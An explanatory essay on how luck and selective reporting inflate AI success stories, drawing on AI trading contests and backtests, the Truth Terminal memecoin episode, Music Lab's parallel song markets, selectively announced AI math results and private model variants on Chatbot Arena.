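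The new winner was Grok 4.20. Sina reports that it gained 34.59% when it could see its rivals' results and 12.11% across all four sets of rules. That implies an average of about 4.6% under the other three. The 34.59% is the best of 32 results. The overall gain is better evidence of skill, because it averages four accounts and the field lost heavily. But all four accounts traded the same few stocks during the same two weeks, so one correct bet on the market could have raised all four returns.

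Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, has tracked 11 live trading arenas for AI models. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model was profitable in only two. A profitable winner is weak evidence of skill because almost any contest will produce one. If each of eight models has only a 30% chance of ending in profit, and their results are independent, at least one will profit 94% of the time.

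The median is a better guide to how a typical model performs, but it still needs a baseline, because the direction of the market affects every balance. Fees also reduce every active trader's balance. In Alpha Arena's first season, Qwen paid $1,654 in fees over 17 days, about 17% of its initial stake. A random trader who traded as often would have lost money on average, so a losing median doesn't show that the models chose worse than chance, though it does mean that a typical user would have done better to keep the money in cash.

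### The same markets, 91 times

A live contest such as Alpha Arena or Agent Market Arena can't be repeated to see whether the same model would win again, because each trading day happens only once. A backtest can be repeated, but the model's training data may include information about the period being tested. FinSABER, for example, tests AI strategies on two decades of prices for more than 100 assets, and the models' training data may cover all of those years. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) built a backtest that tries to control for this problem and ran it enough times to measure luck directly.

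The test covers three periods in the American stock market: the bear market of 2022, the crash and rebound of 2020, and a rising market from January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, a model received data and news on 56 large companies and chose what to buy or sell. It started with $100,000, could hold at most ten stocks, and could not borrow or bet on falling prices. Every order took effect at the next morning's opening price and incurred a charge for trading costs.

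Wang was careful about the timing of news because a small mistake can create the appearance of skill. One simple rule was to buy a stock after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, this rule gained 0.32% per trade. But many companies report in the evening, so trades were being made at 4 p.m. prices on news that came out later. When each headline was used only after it was published and trades were made at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

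The models' memory of past stock moves was harder to remove. Without any data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved during 20-day windows of 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves (1 would be a perfect ranking). For the period after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly different from zero. Wang therefore ran each period both with real names and dates and with aliases in their place ("blind"). The named runs earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the models held more stock, but they did not have a larger number of significant alphas than the blind runs. The models did not seem to profit from what they remembered of 2022.

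The table gives average returns in the blind runs, in percent. The equal-weight portfolio holds all 56 stocks.

| Model or reference | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | −8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
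| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | 10.6 |
| S&P 500 index fund | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |
| Equal-weight portfolio | 11.4 | −12.4 | 40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |

All six models did much better than the index fund in 2022, but this doesn't necessarily show skill at avoiding losses. On an average day that year they held only 44% of their money in stocks, so they lost less when stocks fell. They did not time the 2020 crash well. On average they had 69% in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

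Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks like the best trader in the table. It beat the index fund by eight points in 2020, and it ranked first, second and first among the six models. If all six were equally good and their ranks were random, one of them would do at least this well about 11% of the time. It also had only one run per period, and a single run is more likely to be extreme than the average of several. In 2020 it trailed the equal-weight portfolio, which required no choices except the list of stocks. Wang drew up that list from today's largest companies, so it favours stocks that went on to do well.

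Trend following earned more than any model in 2026 and 2020, which Wang treats as evidence against the models. But trend following was also the best of the five rules that the study tested. The other four rules earned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, and four of the six models earned more than any of them.

Wang found no significant alpha in any of the 91 runs, blind or named, after accounting for exposure to the market, small companies, growth stocks and momentum. The largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. If the runs had been independent, luck alone should have produced four or five significant results. Their absence reflects how similar the runs were, since copies of the same model often make similar trades in the same market. With 18 independent results, one for each model in each period, luck would produce no significant result about 40% of the time.

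A single run could have missed a very valuable skill, such as a true alpha of 5% a year. The standard error of alpha in one run was typically 7.2 percentage points a year, so a model with that skill would need more than eight years of trading to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. The average alpha over all runs, which is a stronger test, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This nearly rules out a positive alpha for these models as a group in these markets, but not a small positive alpha for one of them.

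Wang also measured the effect of chance on results. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in their random seed (the number that set the aliases in the blind runs), ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

If the differences between runs follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between pairs of runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run. Six equally good models would then end up roughly 9 points apart from best to worst, given that some had six blind runs in 2026 and others only one. The observed gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models is therefore no larger than chance would produce, provided that luck in 2026 was typical of the three periods.

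### Scoring 9,101 decisions

A run has one final return but may contain hundreds of decisions. Wang scored all 9,101 purchases and sales in the 91 runs by comparing each stock with the index fund over the next five trading days. Purchases scored positively if the stock beat the fund, and sales did if it fell behind. The average score was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, and half the decisions had positive scores. Buying a stock and selling it again cost at least 0.10%, which would roughly cancel even an edge at the top of that interval.

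Stocks that the models sold beat the index fund by 0.32% over the next five days, with a t-statistic of 2.2, so the models would have done better to keep them. But after 20 days, the stocks they had bought and those they had sold were both about 1% ahead of the fund. Both groups came from the same list of successful companies, so comparing the purchases only with the index would have made them look skilful.

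To remove that advantage, Wang compared each run with a no-skill baseline of 1,000 simulations, which kept the date and direction of each trade but replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector. A model that chose at random within its sectors would average the 50th percentile of these simulations, and the real runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance would produce four or five at each end. If some models had been clearly skilled and the rest average, the excess would have been only at the top.

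Wang also found that the five models that actively traded all favoured stocks with positive news, but the news score had almost no relation to the following week's returns (a rank correlation of 0.004). In further runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, neither removing the headlines nor replacing them with another company's measurably reduced the models' returns. A plausible explanation for a trade, such as strong earnings, is therefore poor evidence that the trade was skilful.

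In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna reliably followed a prompt telling it to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets. Its average share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. The effect on returns was unclear, with an interval from −19.4 to 4.5 points. Six pairs were enough to show that the model followed the rule because luck affected its holdings far less than its returns.

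### Thousands of accounts with one model

If thousands of copies of the same model trade, differences between models can't explain why some succeed. DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents, ran such an experiment for 21 days in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency. One version of Alibaba's Qwen traded 12 memecoins (tokens whose prices depend mostly on attention) for every account. The median account ended with 49.2% of its stake, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

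About 570 owners could still say that their AI agent had made money. Barton and colleagues report the median result but not the maximum, which can be roughly estimated. If the logarithms of the final values follow a bell curve that fits the median and the share of profitable accounts, the best of the 3,505 accounts would typically end with about 6.5 times its stake. Its owner might well have concluded that Qwen was a brilliant trader, although the typical user of the same model lost half their money.

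The accounts differed in more than luck, because users could write instructions and adjust five settings, such as how often the agent traded and how much it spent. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, were profitable 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among 87 owners who used the settings and the strategy form but never the chat, 41% made a profit.

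If the accounts had been independent, the difference between 41% of the 87 owners and 16.2% overall would be far too large to attribute to luck. But on the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour, so a group of similar accounts could be lucky together. The 87 owners were also the most successful of several groups the researchers compared. Users chose their own settings, and those who wrote careful instructions may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that concrete instructions caused the profits.

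Some settings must have affected results because of fees. Every swap cost 2.3% of the amount traded, so 30 swaps of an entire balance would have halved it even if prices had not moved. Agents traded on 2.8% of the occasions when the system consulted them at the lowest activity setting, and on 16.8% at the highest. A user who chose a low setting could therefore finish well ahead of one who chose a high setting, even if the agent chose tokens equally well for both.

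Giving several accounts identical settings shows how far apart luck can push their results. Barton and colleagues report such comparisons from a second system, where 500 to 599 agents traded cryptocurrency contracts at live prices, mostly with imaginary money, from June to August 2026. In one test, identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. In others, pairs of agents with the same set-up but schedules 15 minutes apart made −$88 and +$21; +$17 and −$38; and +$9 and −$75. The researchers conclude that most of the differences people compare are smaller than those caused by this timing luck.

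Success also did not persist, as an agent's rank in one period had a correlation of only 0.018 with its rank in the next. The researchers grouped the agents by trading style, prompt and starting date, and found no group with a reliably positive result. They had earlier announced two groups as the only profitable ones, but withdrew both claims after checking which days each group had traded on. Because agents that trade on the same day share the same market, treating every position as independent made the confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow.

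The second group of agents lost $217,000 in about seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over one week in August, 15% of its active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so survivorship bias may have inflated its figure. But the laboratory had little reason to exaggerate its own product's losses.

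Users' settings explained which agents took dangerous risks, though nothing the researchers tested gave the agents an advantage in predicting prices. Agents that followed price trends at the highest trading frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because losses have used up the money behind it. Trend-following agents at lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions.

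### Stronger models, better data and silent winners

These results are weaker evidence about the best AI trader that someone could build. Wang tested small and mid-size models that answered once per decision, without tools or long-term memory. Azhang says language models need sophisticated software and data "to even give them a chance". Moran expects an agent from one of the arenas would do better inside a leading hedge fund, with proprietary research and faster execution.

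Some evidence on stronger models comes from June 2026, when DX Research Group replayed 416 real trading situations to three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The group scored each choice by how far it fell short of the best achievable result. Each model's average shortfall was between 2.63% and 2.64%, and no difference between the models was statistically significant.

When the researchers gave the models the same situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, compared with about 90% to 95% for two Qwen models. Its choices were still no better than chance on average, so consistency did not indicate skill here. A model that makes the same unprofitable trade every time would also be consistent. The situations came from only seven days, however, so the test could easily have missed a small advantage that would add up over a year.

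Better information might help in narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs an AI-driven fund, gives ten models access to company filings, analysts' forecasts and web searches, and asks them to predict earnings. ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. To count as evidence of skill, that figure needs to be corrected for selection, because it is the best result from ten models over several quarters. It also needs correcting for the base rate, because a program that always predicts good news would score well in a quarter when most companies beat the forecasts. Even correct predictions earn nothing if prices already reflect them.

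Faster data may not be enough either. Wang checked what an agent could have earned in 2026 by trading soon after headlines about ten large companies. After earnings and guidance news, the stocks moved 0.40% in the expected direction within about an hour, relative to the index fund, which suggests that a quick trader might profit. But in the last 58 trading days, for which Wang had five-minute prices, even trading within minutes earned nothing measurable, though that sample contained only 38 such events.

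Nof1 has said Alpha Arena's second season will let models search the web, think longer and take several steps before they trade. Sina reported on 27 November 2026 that the season had not yet started.

Public contests may also miss the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He added that when such strategies do start working, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on an edge pays better than publicising it. If he is right, the lack of a publicly known bot with a lasting edge is only weak evidence that none exists.

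## What did the fortune of the chatbot Truth Terminal show?

In October 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal became famous as the first AI millionaire. Strangers had sent it cryptocurrency tokens whose price then soared, so this fortune, the best known of any AI agent's, did not come from trading. The tokens had value because the chatbot was popular, and online popularity is a noisy measure of quality.

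### Eight histories of the same songs

A song or a post becomes popular, or fails to, only once, so nobody can see how differently things might have gone. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by creating several copies of the same market. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided them at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. Every world had the same songs, started with zero downloads and drew on the same kind of people.

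A song's quality was measured by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in this independent group. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid.

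Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A hit was therefore fair evidence that a song was not among the worst, but poor evidence that it was the best. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

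A huge audience can add little evidence, as a simple model shows. Suppose two songs compete, and two in three listeners prefer the better one. If 100 listeners choose independently, the better song ends up behind less than once in a thousand times. Now suppose that only the first three listeners choose for themselves, that two of them pick the better song, and that everyone after them copies a randomly chosen earlier download. The better song then ends up behind about a quarter of the time, whether a hundred people follow or a million. The later downloads add no information about quality to the first three. Parallel worlds do add information. If the same song led in all eight such worlds, the odds that it was the better one would be 3⁸, or about 6,600, to 1.

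### How much of a post's spread is predictable?

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) measured the role of luck in popularity by trying to forecast how popular posts would be. They took 852 million posts with links from one month on Twitter (now X) and predicted how often people would share each one, using only information available before it was posted. They scored the forecasts by R², the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts explain. In the skill-plus-luck model, even a perfect forecaster could explain only the variance that is not due to luck.

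A post's content was almost useless for prediction. Its topic, source and even the past success of the same link gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as follower count, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had shared that person's earlier posts brought it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the fullest data. This record of past sharing did almost as well alone as all the features together.

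More than half of the variance remained unexplained, and some of it may come from missing data rather than luck. To estimate how much luck could matter, Martin and colleagues simulated billions of posts spreading through an artificial network, where they knew who started each post and how contagious it was. With realistic settings and equally contagious posts, a perfect forecaster would reach an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% around its average, the limit fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious posts spread further and less predictably. The simulated network was much simpler than a real one, so these limits are rough.

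A chatbot's account that has done well tends to do well again, but its record reflects both the ability of whoever writes the posts and the audience that already follows the account. A single viral post is weak evidence of either.

### Who did what

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model (training it further) on his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to Pirate Wires, he wanted a copy of himself, but a coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The resulting character was cruder and more attention-seeking than he had planned, so even the personality that attracted an audience was partly an accident.

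The bot's posts began to appear on X in June 2024. Accounts differ on whether it posts independently. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* describes it as able to post without human intervention, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call it autonomous. But Walker, in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, a BBC article based on interviews with Ayrey, reports that it can't post without him. Ayrey chooses among its possible replies, and asks for more when it is about to post something truly horrible. He says he tries to pick the reply that best represents the AI's intent. If he had picked the funniest of ten each time, readers would have seen posts about 1.5 standard deviations funnier than the bot's average, by the same calculation as for the luckiest of ten traders.

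In July 2024 the bot talked with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on X. It asked for money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey, and Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Getting the money took some ability to amuse or persuade, but no trading. According to Helm in *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!*, Ayrey's experiments had been a quirky passion project before Andreessen's gift. The gift also brought press coverage that the bot could not have bought for $50,000.

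On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new memecoin, Goatseus Maximus or GOAT. The name came from an obscene internet meme that the bot often wrote about. The bot had picked up the theme from an earlier experiment in which Ayrey let chatbots talk to each other and goaded them. Ayrey says that neither he nor the bot created the coin. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, says that its creator is unknown, but that Ayrey had signalled in August that he planned something similar.

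Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls the bot's endorsement of GOAT an "apparently independent choice". By Ayrey's account, he asked the bot several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and approved the post after the bot endorsed the coin in nearly every answer. The bot chose between the two, but Ayrey's question left out the option of ignoring the coin. He also praised GOAT online and soon reported owning 1.25 million tokens.

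An X user then asked the bot for a wallet address so they could send it some GOAT, and it replied with one. People often give a memecoin to the figure it celebrates, hoping the figure will promote it and raise the price of the tokens they kept. The bot received more gifts as the price rose.

None of these steps required the bot to judge what a token was worth or when to buy or sell it. A wallet with no AI behind it would have gained as much if it had received the same gifts.

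### From $38 to $2.6 million and back

Lazar reports that the bot held about 1.93 million GOAT when it became a millionaire on 20 October. The table shows what that many tokens would be worth at several prices. The lowest and highest prices come from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*, and the latest comes from Delta's *Goatseus Maximus*.

| Date | Price of one GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT |
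|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, all-time low | $0.0000195 | $38 |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $1.0 million |
| 17 November 2024, all-time high | $1.36 | $2.6 million |
| 12 August 2026 | $0.0138 | $27,000 |

Gifts of other memecoins made the wallet worth much more than this. The Block even attributes the first million to a surge in one of them, Fartcoin. Walker's article puts the wallet's peak value at about $50 million in one place and more than $66 million in another.

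Some of the excitement came from confusing the value of the bot's wallet with the total value of the coin. The Daily Dot traces the story's spread to a viral post, which it interprets as claiming that the AI was essentially worth $150 million. That was the value of all GOAT in existence, nearly a billion tokens. The bot owned about 0.2% of them, worth roughly $290,000.

Even the value of a wallet can far exceed what its owner could withdraw. Many memecoins trade through an automated pool, which holds tokens and money and sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 5 million tokens and $5 million, so that a token costs $1, and somebody owns another 20 million tokens, worth $20 million on paper. Selling them all would increase the pool's tokens fivefold, to 25 million, so its money would fall to a fifth, or $1 million. The seller would get $4 million,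 and the price would fall to 4 cents (ignoring fees and other traders).

Ayrey's team seems to have faced this problem. In January 2025, Ayrey sold 15 million Fartcoin from the wallet in a private deal. At that month's price of about $1.45, they were worth nearly $22 million on paper, although the buyer may have paid less. According to CryptoRank, the deal avoided the open market, and the buyer was supposed to hold the tokens long term to keep the price from crashing. So some of the fortune probably did become spendable, but through a person's negotiation rather than the bot's trading. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* notes that the bot doesn't hold its own keys, and that moving the funds required approval from Ayrey and other members of a council. A planned non-profit is meant to own the wallets until the law lets an AI own property, but its legal structure was still unfinished in 2026.

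By 2026 GOAT had lost about 99% of its peak value, and Solana Compass says the bot's holdings, almost all donated memecoins, had also lost much of their value. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) puts the bot's assets at only $17,485 on 30 November 2025. That figure may be incomplete, because Ayrey says he moved the assets to a more secure wallet after hackers took over his X account in late October 2024. The study also lists Truth Terminal among projects without publicly verifiable wallet addresses, yet includes it in an analysis limited to projects with public wallets.

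### Eleven AI projects and 925,323 token holders

Truth Terminal was one of many crypto projects that advertised an AI agent. Yu and colleagues surveyed more than 1,900 projects tagged as AI and classified 1,035 as trading or investment agents. They then examined ten prominent ones, including Truth Terminal and Alpha Arena. Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. The study lists Truth Terminal as a source of investment advice, not as a trader.

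For the four projects with public wallet addresses, the researchers could see every transaction but could not verify whether an AI or a person had started it. A team behind one of the two main software frameworks told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The team behind the other said that few of the more than 17,000 agents launched on its platform could carry out advanced trades.

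The researchers also measured profits for 11 projects, including Truth Terminal, and for the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. The projects' own treasuries had a net gain of $34.3 million, mostly unrealized. Token holders had together lost $191.7 million by the end of February 2026. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks, while SOL, the main currency of the blockchain they run on, fell by 54% from peak to trough during the study. About 62% of the wallets lost money, and 1% of the profitable wallets made 81% of all gains.

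The combined loss is less representative than it looks. Holders of a single project, Aiccelerate DAO, lost about $166 million (their average result multiplied by their number), though they made up only 1% of the wallets. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million. Some of these large losses may be errors, because the method infers trades from daily balances and can't distinguish a gift or a newly issued token from a purchase. The medians are more robust, and they are close to zero for most projects. Holders of GOAT did better than most, gaining $24.1 million in total, but the median holder lost one cent and only 36% made a profit.

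The same flaw affects the treasuries. Truth Terminal's treasury shows a loss, although it received nearly everything in it for free. If a donated token is worth $1 on arrival and falls to 1 cent, that counts as a loss of 99 cents. The figure therefore measures how far prices have fallen since the gifts arrived and contains almost no information about trading skill. The profits of other treasuries may be similarly misleading.

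Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third at Ava Labs, a blockchain developer. Their employers benefit if the public thinks well of crypto, which makes the unfavourable numbers more credible. The same interest is a reason for caution about the researchers' interpretation that the losses reflect an immature market rather than a flaw in the idea of such agents.

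A boom and bust of this kind can happen without AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective $3.8 billion*, reports losses about 20 times as large among a similar number of people who bought a coin named after the American president. The two studies may have counted losses differently, but in both cases buyers were betting on the fame of the figure behind the token.

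### Did the bot have a different kind of skill?

Even so, Truth Terminal arguably did something remarkable. Lazar, a philosopher, acknowledges that the bot depended on people but sees the episode as an early sign of an economy in which AI agents take part alongside them. The bot attracted an audience, obtained $50,000 from an experienced investor, and endorsed a coin that was soon worth more than $1 billion. Few people could do the same. Holding attention and persuading others to hand over money are also capabilities, and potentially more dangerous than trading. Walker quotes the political scientist Kevin Munger, who expects people to use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money".

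There is some evidence that the bot affected the price of GOAT, which plummeted when someone wrongly concluded from a spelling mistake that a human was writing the posts. Buyers evidently cared whether the author was an AI. But this also suggests they were paying partly for the novelty of an AI author, which a second bot with equally good jokes would not have.

The evidence that the endorsement caused the rise is weaker. Many bots on X promote new coins based on whatever meme is spreading, so many coins were competing for attention, and whichever account inspired the winner would have looked influential afterwards. Shortly before GOAT, somebody launched a coin in honour of another AI account, Fi, and it didn't take off. Fartcoin, Truth Terminal's apparent second success, adds little independent evidence because it rose within months of GOAT, in the same craze and probably among many of the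 same buyers.

In October 2025 the bot still had nearly 250,000 followers, but GOAT had lost more than 90% of its peak value. The evidence that the bot and Ayrey together can hold attention is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can move a market whenever they choose.

### Testing whether it could happen again

An experiment could measure the account's influence without costing its followers money. Ayrey could publish a list of 20 pairs of little-known songs, matched for popularity, and flip a coin to decide which song in each pair the bot would recommend. If the recommendations had no effect, the recommended song would gain more listeners than the other in about ten pairs. The chance of it doing so in 15 or more pairs would be about 2%.

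A positive result would still not show whether the bot's ability or its fame was responsible. Since an account's past success strongly predicts its future success, a test of the bot's ability would need new accounts that nobody connects with Ayrey or Andreessen. Several copies of the bot could each run one, alongside accounts run by people and by an ordinary chatbot. If the copies regularly gained more followers than the others, the original's popularity would look much less like an accident. If one copy gained many followers and the rest gained few, its success would resemble that of a Music Lab song that became a hit in only one world.

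Such a test would also need proof that nobody was choosing the posts. Nous Research describes one way to provide it, which its staff and another team built for a bot called TEE_HEE. The bot runs inside a sealed part of a processor, which creates the account's password and the wallet's key and never reveals them to the developers. The hardware also issues a certificate showing which program is running, so outsiders can check it against the published code. The arrangement lasts only seven days, after which the developers can recover the account, and it relies on an outside company to run the language model honestly. Within those limits, it could show that a bot had posted without human help. The demonstration, in which TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes, doesn't show whether anybody would have made such a bot rich.

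## How are AI success stories selected before the public hears them?

Suppose 10,000 people each give an AI agent the same task, and the agent succeeds 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least one person sees a success is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. That chance would be almost the same if the agent succeeded 50% of the time, so hearing a success story barely helps to distinguish between the two success rates.

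The two agents are easy to tell apart by how often they succeed. Across the 10,000 people, the weaker agent would produce about ten successes and the stronger about 5,000. If an observer picks one of those people at random and learns that the agent succeeded, that result is 500 times as probable with the stronger agent.

People also report successes and failures at different rates. Among the stories that reach the public,

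odds of success among stories = odds of success among attempts × (chance that a success gets reported / chance that a failure gets reported)

If people post one in five successes and one in 1,000 failures, a success is 200 times as likely to be posted as a failure. Two-thirds of the posted stories about an agent that works 1% of the time will then describe successes. When a story has to pass several filters in a row, these ratios multiply. If users, a social media platform and a newspaper are each ten times as likely to pass on a success as a failure, a success is 1,000 times as likely to be published, and 91% of the published stories about the same agent describe successes.

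### The runs that developers show

A developer usually knows how many attempts failed and can choose whether to disclose the number. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, made by an internal version of its Astra model for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

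A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guesses that the ten solved conjectures were at most 1% to 5% of those OpenAI tried, and recalls its researcher Noam Brown saying that the model had failed on others. A 1% to 5% success rate would mean 200 to 1,000 attempted problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution cost up to $40,000 to $200,000. That may still be cheap for a problem that had gone unsolved for a decade, but it is 20 to 100 times the published figure.

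OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that, by OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Both rates could be accurate, since they may come from different sets of problems.

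The October release still leaves out much of how each proof was produced. Leech and colleagues note that only ten proofs come with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. But the most spectacular one, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them, did not come from the standard procedure. A reader who assumed that it also took about three hours would badly underestimate what it required.

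The mathematician Terence Tao raised the general problem in a 2026 lecture. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes his summary of reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not". He also complained that developers often don't disclose the cost, that outsiders can't tell how much human mathematicians guided the model, and that part of a solution may already have been in the literature.

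Developers can also choose how to count. An agent that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, so a developer could report its success rate as 20% or 89%. Pooling results from different systems also raises the score. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its October 2026 round, according to First Proof (2026), each of the ten problems was answered correctly by at least one system, the best single system answered nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven, so a headline could truthfully report any of these as AI's score.

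### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read the answers of two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model, on a scale much like chess ratings. Developers advertise high scores, and the press reports them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. They counted ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

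To measure the role of luck, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operator, LMArena, that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise.

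That is correct, but a developer can exploit ordinary noise by entering many versions. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models should score about 22 points above their true level. That is more than the gap that contained four rivals.

Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about the size of the effect. Their paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation draws scores, and that this width determines the answer. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the expected-best calculation, 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about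 5 points, while 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27.

A spread of 5 points is plausible for identical models with thousands of votes each, but variants under development also differ in quality. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059 when the researchers entered them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it was probably real. LMArena argues that a good benchmark is meant to find the better version, and users do gain if the developer then releases it. Singh and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one available to the public.

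The part of a score that comes from luck shrinks as people continue to vote. If the published score pools 3,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the luck remains. After 27,000 new votes, 10% remains. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to label the model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. News stories about a new leader tend to appear on the day of release, before the new votes arrive.

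Both sides have interests at stake, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. LMArena also says that its policy on private tests has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may use them, although the researchers found no academic laboratory that had. The researchers mainly recommend publishing every score permanently, along with a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of three identical variants would still be expected to score about 9 points above its true level, but publishing the losing scores would let readers correct for this with the methods for picked winners.

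### Users and prediction markets

Users choose whether to report their results, and the ones who made money have the best reason to post. When one language model traded cryptocurrency for thousands of accounts, most of the accounts lost money, but hundreds of owners could truthfully have posted about a profit.

Viral posts about bots that made a fortune on a prediction market are doubtful for the same reason. In these markets, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract on an event with a 10% chance costs about 10 cents. If all prices are fair, no strategy can change a trader's expected balance. Since the balance can't fall below zero, the chance of multiplying it by 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000. A trader who bets the whole balance on 10-cent contracts three times in a row has exactly that chance.

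If 10,000 people each give a bot $100 and let it bet this way, about ten of the bots will turn $100 into $100,000, or somewhat fewer after fees. Their owners could all post genuine screenshots. The other 9,990 or so bots will lose everything, and few people would post about losing $100.

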